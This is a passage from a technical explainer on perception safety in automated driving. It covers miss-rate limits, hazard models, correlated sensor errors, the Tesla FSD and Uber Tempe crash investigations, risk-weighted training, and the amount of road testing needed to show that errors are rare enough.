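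They measured how often the detector missed the car directly ahead in recordings from Karlsruhe, and treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m as crowded:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
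| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the last row gives about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assumed that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 m. Their final limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

At 36,000 frames per hour, this upper limit corresponds to a crash every 126 hours, or roughly every 5,000 km. The limit rests on pessimistic assumptions, so the true rate could be much lower, but the limit is far too weak to support a claim that the car is safe.

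Almost 90% of the total comes from the crowded scenes, even though the detector's measured miss rate was lower there. With only 67 frames, that rate is imprecise and needs a large margin. Using the measured 4.5% without a margin would reduce the probability for crowded scenes from 0.00206 to about 0.0000001, nearly 20,000 times less. The easiest way to improve this safety case is therefore to test more crowded scenes, which might lower the limit considerably without any change to the detector.

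The other weak point is the assumption that misses in successive frames are independent. That assumption makes the requirement surprisingly easy to meet. At 40 km/h the car makes 80 approaches an hour, so a target of one crash per million hours allows one dangerous sequence in 80 million approaches. A detector could achieve this while missing the stopped car in 3.8% of frames. Oboril and colleagues, who counted every severe missed frame as a possible crash, would permit one such frame in 3.6 billion at their frame rate. The two figures are for different traffic and slightly different errors, but most of the gap comes from how many missed frames it takes to cause a crash and whether those misses are independent.

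Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If one stopped car in 10,000 were like this, it would add one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches and double their limit, while raising the average miss rate per frame by only about 0.01 percentage points.

Engineers can reuse most of the template when they change the detector. When they retrain the network, they have to measure the miss rates again, but the scenarios, their frequencies and the number of misses that cause a crash generally stay the same. Unlike a general score such as recall, the calculation also shows which condition contributes most of the risk.

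### A year of road hazards

The models described so far mostly assume that the car responds correctly to whatever it perceives. Researchers at City, University of London and Intel dropped this assumption and modelled driving as a random sequence of states. The car drives in normal conditions until a hazard appears, such as a vehicle ahead that is suddenly too close. It either perceives the hazard at once or overlooks it for a while, and either state can end in an accident or a return to normal conditions.

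In the 2022 version, Popov and colleagues used the same German motorway footage as Oboril and colleagues. On average, a hazard began after about 18 seconds of normal driving and lasted about four seconds. At that rate, a car would meet around 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of continuous driving. If perception missed one hazard in 10,000, the car had almost a 2% chance of a severe accident in that time. Missing five in 10,000 raised the chance to about 8%.

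These results depend on how often a late detection leads to an accident, which nobody has measured. Popov and colleagues assumed that it happens only about once or twice in 10,000 cases. The car overlooks 150 of the 1.5 million hazards, so at one accident per 10,000 late detections, the probability of an accident in the year is about 1.5%. At one per 100, it would be almost 80%, and the permitted rate of overlooked hazards would have to fall by a factor of 100 to compensate.

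The paper also reports that lengthening the delay before the car notices an overlooked hazard, even tenfold, makes no visible difference. This is because the model's accident probability is the same after a delay of any length, whereas on a real road half a second can determine whether a car stops in time.

The car's response to hazards that it perceives correctly had a much stronger effect. When the software responded wrongly to one in a million of them, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours rose to about 80%. The car overlooks few hazards and has to respond to all the others, about 160 an hour, so one wrong response in a million causes an accident roughly every 6,200 hours, even if perception never fails. A team aiming for one crash per million hours would miss its target by a factor of 160 and could not fix this by improving the detector. Oboril and colleagues left planning errors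 out of their model because they expected formal safety rules to prevent them, so their permitted miss rate is valid only if those rules work almost perfectly.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to multi-lane roads with intersections. The extended model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, is travelling faster than 54 km/h, and has to brake. Accidents at higher speeds count as serious and the rest as minor.

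When perception missed one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was 0.1%, and the chance of a minor one was 0.12%. Reducing the misses tenfold reduced both figures tenfold. Perception failures caused the most serious accidents on fast stretches between intersections, but at low speed they did more damage at intersections. Popov and colleagues therefore advise developers to improve perception on fast, open roads first.

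Failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, again mattered more. At the higher of the two failure rates tested, the chance of an accident of either kind exceeded 3%. In ten further experiments that varied several assumptions at once, the results fell into two groups according to how often the policy failed after a timely detection. The other assumptions hardly affected the outcome.

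This ranking is convincing only within the ranges they chose. They compared the probability of overlooking a hazard with the policy's failure rate, which is a different quantity. They also considered only perception systems that overlook at most one hazard in 1,000, which they call very optimistic by the standards of image-recognition benchmarks. If the detector were worse, or an overlooked hazard were more likely to end in a crash, perception could easily become the larger problem.

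The two versions also differ widely. If perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the chance of a severe accident in 9,100 hours is almost 2% in the 2022 model and about 0.01% in the 2025 model. The models use different roads, definitions of a hazard and assumed accident probabilities. A developer who applied a permitted error rate from either model to another road could be wrong by a factor of 200.

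Popov and colleagues recommend such models mainly for early design, when a team is dividing the permitted failures between perception and planning and deciding which quantities to measure carefully. They do not expect the models to replace experience on the road. Once a company has driven enough to know its accident rate precisely, counting the accidents would give a more certain estimate than running the same data through the model.

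## Errors that occur together, and the limits of redundancy

A car has two kinds of backup against missing a pedestrian. It records many images of the same person, and it usually has more than one type of sensor. Both work well if errors are independent, which is an assumption in most of the calculations so far. But whatever makes a detector miss someone in one image is often still there in the next, and a condition that impairs the camera may impair the lidar too.

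### Misses that last

Missed frames are more dangerous when they cluster. Oboril and colleagues compare two detectors over 1,000 consecutive frames. One loses an object once, for 500 frames, while the other loses it 100 times, for five frames each. Both have an error rate of 50%. At 30 frames a second, the first detector's gap lasts almost 17 seconds, while each of the second's lasts a sixth of a second. With the second detector, the car would probably still brake in time, unless its software discarded the object's track after every gap.

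Clustered misses also weaken rules that combine several images. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images, and the car brakes if the detector finds the pedestrian in most of the images. The table compares two ways the misses could be distributed. In the first, every image has the same 10% chance of a miss. In the second, one pedestrian in ten is hard to see, perhaps because of dark clothes, and the detector misses that person in 82% of images. It misses the other nine in 2% of images, so the average is still 10%.

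| Images available | Pedestrians missed if errors are independent | Pedestrians missed if one in ten is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 9.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 9.9% |

Waiting for nine images instead of three cuts failures by a factor of about 30 if errors are independent, but makes the result slightly worse if they are clustered, because the detector mostly misses the hard-to-detect pedestrians in the extra images too. The car also travels another 1.7 m during the wait.

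Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, deal with this by counting runs of errors instead of single errors. The rate of runs with at least j errors is

rate(j) = rate(j − 1) × (probability that the next measurement is also wrong)

Suppose a sensor takes 20 measurements a second and starts to miss something ten times an hour. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next measurement, about 3.9 misses an hour last at least half a second, or ten measurements (10 × 0.9⁹). If the chance is 50%, a miss that long happens about once in 51 hours. If errors were independent, a miss that long would practically never happen. A team that records only the number of missed frames cannot calculate this, so it also needs to record how long each miss lasts.

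Berk and colleagues attribute these runs of errors to causes that last a few seconds, such as low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object. They treat the weather over minutes or hours separately, as a factor that changes how often runs begin.

### Two sensors out of three

A car with three sensors can be set to brake when at least two of them detect an obstacle. A single false alarm then won't stop the car, as it would if one detection were enough, and a single miss won't prevent it from stopping, as it would if all three had to detect the obstacle.

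In the BMW example introduced earlier, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's miss probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. The probability that at least two sensors miss the pedestrian is then

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = (2 + 3 + 6) / 1,002² − 12 / 1,002³ = 0.000011

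The last term is there because the first three count the case of all three sensors missing three times.

They assume independence "in this first analysis" because the camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles. Suppose instead that, in one encounter out of 10,000, some common cause such as thick spray from a truck defeats at least two of the sensors. The probability of failure is then

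0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000011 = 0.000111

The car now fails about once in 9,000 encounters, ten times as often as the first estimate. Making all three sensors perfect in every other situation would reduce failures only from 111 to 100 per million encounters.

The original test would probably not reveal the problem. A common cause with a probability of one in 10,000 per encounter has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 encounters. The team could therefore record the same 0, 1 and 2 misses with either car.

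A common cause can also affect otherwise unrelated parts of the car. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. Suppose it rains in 10% of encounters, and the car needs a long stopping distance only then. It detects pedestrians late in 20% of encounters in rain and 1% in the dry, which is 2.9% overall. If late detection and a slippery road were independent, they would coincide in 2.9% × 10% = 0.29% of encounters. They actually coincide in 10% × 20% = 2%, about seven times as often.

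### How fog links a camera and a lidar

In the fault tree for the parked vans, the camera detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the lidar detector misses 2%. If their errors are independent, both miss the pedestrian in 200 of every million encounters.

Now suppose that 1% of encounters happen in dense fog, where the camera detector misses half of all pedestrians and the lidar detector misses 60%. Elsewhere they miss about 0.5% and 1.4%, so their overall rates are still 1% and 2%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the combined rate is

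0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.00505 × 0.01414 = 0.00307

Both detectors now miss the pedestrian in about 3,070 of every million encounters, 15 times the original figure, and 98% of these failures happen in fog. The company could prevent most of them by excluding dense fog from the operational design domain, but the car would then have to recognise fog reliably.

Engineers often summarise this kind of dependence as a correlation, which is 0 if two sensors fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In the fog example it is about 0.2. For the same two detectors, other correlations would have these effects:

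| Correlation | Pedestrians missed by both, per million | Share of the camera's misses that the lidar also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 339 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,590 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 3,680 | 37% |

Even very small correlations between sensor errors matter when each sensor rarely fails. Berk and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, calculated the effect for three identical sensors that each make one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. If the sensors are independent, at least two of them err in the same measurement about once in 2 × 10¹⁸ hours. A correlation of 0.00001 raises that rate by a factor of about 7 million.

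This result comes from assumed correlations, not measurements, and it is less alarming than it sounds, because the slightly correlated system still fails about 30,000 times less often than a single sensor. The comparison mainly shows that the figure for independent sensors was not believable. Berk and colleagues add that modern methods of combining sensor data will probably outperform majority voting.

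Sensors must also do the same job to count as redundant. Berk and colleagues exclude designs in which the camera classifies objects and the radar locates them, because neither sensor can replace the other.

### What researchers have measured in neural networks

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured how often pairs of neural networks made errors on the same images. The images were small pictures of handwritten letters and of animals and machines. Depending on the run, the two networks had different training images, designs or starting values.

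Two networks trained on the same images had an error correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for the other pictures. Changing the design or the starting values made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 for letters and 0.66 for the other pictures. Each network was then wrong on about 10% of the letters. If their errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 1.1% of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5%.

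The errors overlapped most on images where the networks were most confident. For the most confident quarter of the letters, the correlation was 1.0, so when one network was wrong, the other was too. Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels, which make every good network appear to fail. For a car, a confident error shared by both networks is especially dangerous because neither network reports low confidence.

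Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different errors. A mild penalty for shared errors lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. An extreme penalty brought the correlation just below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Giving the networks different views worked better. Five networks each received the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.24. All five were still wrong at once on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% for equally accurate networks with independent errors.

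These experiments give a reason to doubt that errors are independent, but they do not provide a correlation to use for a real car. Two views of a digit from different angles differ much less than a camera's and a radar's views of a street, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not transfer directly to such sensors. If the correlation were as high as 0.25 and errors were rare, two-out-of-three voting would still fail about half as often as a single sensor under Berk and colleagues' model, so redundancy would help little.

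### Proving that sensors fail separately

A team can find a strong correlation without much data. In 10,000 encounters, the camera detector from the fault tree misses about 100 pedestrians. The lidar detector would miss about two of those if the errors were independent, and about 16 if the correlation were 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 is much harder to distinguish from zero, because the lidar detector would then be expected to miss about three of the 100 instead of two.

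Correlated errors undermine one of the main advantages of redundancy, which is that engineers can test each sensor separately with far less driving. In Berk and colleagues' example, the target for the whole system is one error in 10 million hours. With three independent sensors, each could make an error every 20 hours, and 40 hours of error-free driving would be enough to support the claim. If the sensors always failed together, the test would take 19 million hours. Even at a correlation of 0.0001, it would take up to 5,900 hours.

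The team must also show that the correlation between errors is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing this takes essentially as much data as testing the whole system directly, so road data alone cannot provide the full reduction in testing. The team also needs physical reasons to expect separate failures, along with tests in the conditions most likely to cause joint failures.

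Werling and colleagues recommend keeping any factor that affects several sensors in the risk model, even if its effect on each is weak. They use simulated data to show how a team could overlook a factor's influence. The team measures how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and varies the vehicle's position, its angle, the car's speed and the rain. In 100 runs that change one factor at a time, the angle appears to have no effect, because the team varies it only at low speed, where two of its effects cancel out in the formula behind the data. The effect becomes clear when the team instead tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for a total of 96 runs. For the pedestrian between the vans, this is a reason to test low sun and a wet road together as well as separately.

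### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. It uses only cameras to perceive its surroundings. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras. The software is supposed to warn the driver in time to respond.

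NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that typically precedes a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

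In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These findings are consistent with a common cause. If the warning software judges visibility from the same camera images, glare can hide both the vehicle ahead and the signs of poor visibility. This explanation is still unconfirmed, and NHTSA has asked Tesla how the software recognises poor visibility. The driver is not a fully independent backup either, because low sun, fog and dust also impair human sight. Drivers who receive no warning may not realise that the cameras are impaired even more than their own sight.

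Tesla argues that cameras are enough. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, saying that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). Musk also argued that because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution. In April 2025 Tesla said that a new "direct photon counting" method eliminates the loss of performance in glare.

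Human drivers show that sight is enough for most driving, but they also crash in fog and low sun. Photon counting might remove glare as a common cause of failure. It would probably help less with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

The argument about noise is more serious, since a radar that reports objects that aren't there can make the car brake needlessly. But a sensor that performs worse on average can still be the better backup. Suppose a camera misses 1% of vehicles ahead, half of them because of glare. Adding an equally good camera that the same glare blinds leaves about 0.5% undetected. Adding a radar that misses 5% of vehicles, regardless of glare, leaves 1% × 5% = 0.05%. On its own, the radar misses five times as many vehicles as the second camera, but pairing it with the first camera leaves a tenth as many undetected, provided the car responds when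 either sensor detects something.

The investigation does not show that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. It also does not establish how often FSD crashes in poor visibility, because NHTSA has not published the distance driven in such conditions. The agency suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

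On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that would allow a better comparison, including monthly mileage in each driving mode and the distances at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the document's contents are not public and that its title proves nothing. It also reports that NHTSA wants Tesla to justify changing the poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removing its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The investigation appears to be still open, and it has not led to a recall so far.

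## Balancing missed objects against false alarms

A car that brakes whenever either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both. Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose a single detector's confidence threshold, because a lower threshold detects more half-hidden pedestrians but also produces more false alarms from shadows and posters.

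### How sure the car must be before it brakes

Let p be the probability that a reported pedestrian is real, M the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and F the cost of braking for nothing. If the car drives on, the expected cost is p × M. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Braking is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that a reported object is real exceeds 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake even when 999 out of 1,000 such reports are false.

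The harms vary with the situation. If a truck is following closely, a needless emergency stop might do 50 times as much harm as usual, which raises the threshold to 50 / 1,050, or 4.8%. Needless gentle braking does less harm than a needless emergency stop, so the car can start braking gently on weaker evidence. M is the harm that braking would prevent, either by avoiding a collision or by making it less severe.

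The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a detector's confidence score often isn't one. Kaul and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.1 to all three of their detection systems, but note that it balances misses against false alarms differently in each because developers calibrated the scores differently. On nuScenes, BEVFusion missed 3,865 cars and reported 3,440 that did not exist. An older system, AB3DMOT, missed 3,252 and reported 36,239 that did not exist. Among the errors that Kaul and colleagues rated critical, BEVFusion had 223 more misses and 4,362 fewer false alarms, or about 20 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. If those ratings reflected real danger, AB3DMOT would be the better choice whenever a miss is more than 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, though BEVFusion might still be better with a lower threshold.

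### Why each error needs its own limit

At 30 frames a second, even one false alarm per 100,000 frames means about one an hour. If someone steps out in front of the car once every 100 hours, the car will brake needlessly about 100 times for each real emergency.

The table gives the weighted error total for a hypothetical detector at three thresholds over 100 hours, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1,000. In that time, one pedestrian steps out on the quiet road and 100 step out on the shopping street.

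| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Cost on the quiet road | Cost on the shopping street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 1 every 10 hours | 50 + 10 = 60 | 5,000 + 10 = 5,010 |
| Medium | 1% | 1 an hour | 10 + 100 = 110 | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 |
| Low | 0.5% | 20 an hour | 5 + 2,000 = 2,005 | 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 |

The high threshold is best on the quiet road and the medium one is best on the shopping street, which agrees with the decision rule. On the quiet road, moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 2,250 false alarms for each extra pedestrian detected, so less than 0.1% of the additional reports are real.

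But the lowest-cost threshold can still be unsafe. On the quiet road it misses 50,000 of every million pedestrians, whereas the limit calculated earlier for the whole car was 10 failures per million encounters. Misses and false alarms also endanger different people, so engineers need a separate limit for each. The limit for misses is per encounter, because a miss can happen only when a pedestrian is present, while the limit for false alarms is per hour, because they can happen on an empty road.

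Suppose the company allows one injury in 100 million hours from needless hard braking. Another vehicle is dangerously close behind 5% of the time, and 2% of needless stops at such moments injure someone. The permitted rate is

0.00000001 / (0.05 × 0.02) = 0.00001 an hour

This is one needless hard stop per 100,000 hours, or one in about 11 billion frames. If no threshold meets both limits, the team has to improve the detector, add a sensor or make the car drive more slowly.

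### Waiting for more frames

A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame. If it reports an object only after several detections in a row, it removes brief false alarms, but the car travels farther before it brakes. In the next table, the car is travelling at 30 km/h, about one false alarm begins every hour, as above, and each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame.

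| Detections in a row required | Remaining false alarms | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One an hour | 0 m |
| 3 | One in 4 hours | 0.6 m |
| 5 | One in 15 hours | 1.1 m |
| 10 | One in 470 hours | 2.5 m |

On the dry road assumed earlier, the car needs 8.5 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead and the tracker requires five detections, the car stops with about 40 cm to spare. If the tracker requires ten, the car hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h.

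Waiting does little against false alarms that last. Kaul and colleagues describe a nonexistent car that one system tracked about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds. Responding to it would have taken only moderate braking at any moment, but would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

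| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
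| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software could not detect that Herzberg was crossing because it discarded the record of her movement with each new classification. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing there or elsewhere between junctions.

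The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so it had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second, which it called "action suppression". During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. The car covered about 19 m in that time.

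After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. In terms of the decision rule, Uber had assigned zero value to making a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so reaching the maximum the software allowed took 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even without the delay, braking within this limit would have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later let the force build up four times as quickly, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

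If the car had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 m away, it could have stopped with a deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², well under half of what the software allowed. A false alarm at that distance would have done little harm, so the car could have braked before the hazard was certain. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran its newer software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

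Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Its investigators accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. They objected that the delay, the lack of braking when it could only reduce harm, and the loss of Volvo's system removed layers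 of protection and left as backup an operator who might not be paying attention.

Uber's worry about needless braking had some basis. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. That result came from a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, so it may not hold on faster roads.

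### Unexpected braking in Teslas

Tesla drivers reported the opposite problem, which many called "phantom braking". According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency opened an inquiry in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. The inquiry eventually covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported on 2 July that the agency had closed the inquiry, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers.

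NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 reported incidents, most of them from Tesla's records, and no crashes. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

Kaul and colleagues put any false alarm that slows the car by more than 5 m/s (11 mph) in their most serious category, which covers most of the range of speed losses that Tesla drivers reported. The lack of crashes suggests that even a false alarm of this size seldom causes one when a driver can cancel it. This is weaker evidence for robotaxis, which have nobody to press the accelerator.

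Elon Musk has argued that radar made Tesla's sensor signal noisier, but NHTSA found that some patterns in the company's data matched its switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released software updates to address unexpected braking in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. These counts are a poor measure of how often the braking happened, because complaints also rose after news coverage and the opening of the inquiry. NHTSA did not report whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles. Its investigation of crashes in poor visibility concerns that side of the trade-off. The agency noted that closing the inquiry does not mean that no defect exists.

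### Training that weights errors by their consequences

A threshold only decides which of a detector's reports the car acts on. Developers can also train the detector to make fewer of the errors that matter most. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculated the risk of each possible perception error in each situation, based on how the controller would respond and what would happen next. For a cautious estimate, they averaged only the worst outcomes. They then added this risk to the usual training objective:

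new training loss = usual loss + λ × risk of the error in that situation

λ sets how much the risk counts. One of their tests used a camera to keep a pendulum balanced upright. If the pendulum is leaning, overestimating the lean still produces a push in the right direction, but perceiving the pendulum as upright produces no push at all. The usual loss treats the two errors alike, whereas the new one penalises the second more. The average time before the pendulum fell too far rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500.

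Corso and colleagues also collected more training examples from situations where perception errors affect risk the most. They weighted each situation by the risk with the worst error minus the risk with no error, so a pendulum that will fall whatever the camera reports gets a low weight. They cut the collision risk by up to 37% when they used both techniques on a system that detects other aircraft by camera. The aircraft model described each situation with only five quantities, and they left larger problems, such as driving on a busy street, to later work.

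Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, applied a simpler version to pedestrians in nuScenes. They gave each one a criticality κ between 0 and 1, based on how soon a collision could happen and how far away the person was. The training loss for a pedestrian to whom the detector assigns probability p is

−α × (1 − p)^(2 − κ) × ln(p)

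where α is a constant. If p is 0.6, the loss for the most critical pedestrian is 2.5 times the loss for an irrelevant one.

Lyssenko and colleagues counted a pedestrian as critical if they were within 20 m of the car and a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds. Recall for these pedestrians rose from 88.1% to 90.6% with one detector and from 91.8% to 95.0% with another. The test contained only 159 critical cases, so the gains amount to four and five more detections. Overall precision barely changed, but the researchers did not measure how many false alarms occurred close to the car. About two-thirds of the second detector's reports were false with either loss function.

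Researchers have since applied similar weighting to predictions of where pedestrians will go. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the training loss by a fixed factor whenever a predicted coordinate is off by more than a set distance. This discourages large errors, but the penalty for wrongly predicting that a pedestrian will stay out of the car's path is the same as for an equally large error in the safer direction.

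Weighting errors in training still requires someone to judge how bad each one is. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a risk score that rises as the car gets closer to an unsafe state, such as hitting the vehicle ahead, with weights that the researchers chose by trial and error. If those weights penalize misses too little, lowering the detector's threshold afterwards may detect some of the missed pedestrians, but it will also cause more false alarms.

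## How much testing can show that errors are rare enough

The limit calculated earlier allows the car passing the parked vans to fail to brake in at most one of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian. Suppose it has braked for all 10,000 people who have stepped out so far. A car that just meets the limit would do this 90% of the time, and a car that fails five times as often would do it 61% of the time, so the result does little to tell them apart.

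### The rule of three

If a car fails with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough for this probability to drop to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. After n encounters without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

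A limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters requires 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 encounters without a failure. If someone steps out in front of a car once every 100 hours of driving, that takes 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 4,000 hours a year would need seven and a half years.

"95% confidence" means that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe enough. A car that is safer than the limit can also fail. A car twice as safe as the limit would have at least one failure in 300,000 encounters 78% of the time, and a car ten times as safe would have at least one 26% of the time.

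A failure during the test doesn't prove that the car exceeds the limit, but it does make the test longer. For k failures, n has to be large enough that a car at the limit would have only a 5% chance of k or fewer:

| Failures during the test | Encounters needed | Driving hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 474,000 | 47 million |
| 2 | 630,000 | 63 million |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 105 million |

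The team should choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 300,000 encounters and extends the test to 474,000 only after a failure, the car gets two chances to pass, and a car exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to American road deaths. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

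That is the most favourable case, because even a car as safe as a human driver would probably cause some deaths over that distance. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

Proving a small improvement is also slow. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that, by the RAND method, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that cars 20% safer than human drivers are safer at all. The same formula gives about 22 billion miles for the 10% improvement that Kalra and Groves would accept before sales begin.

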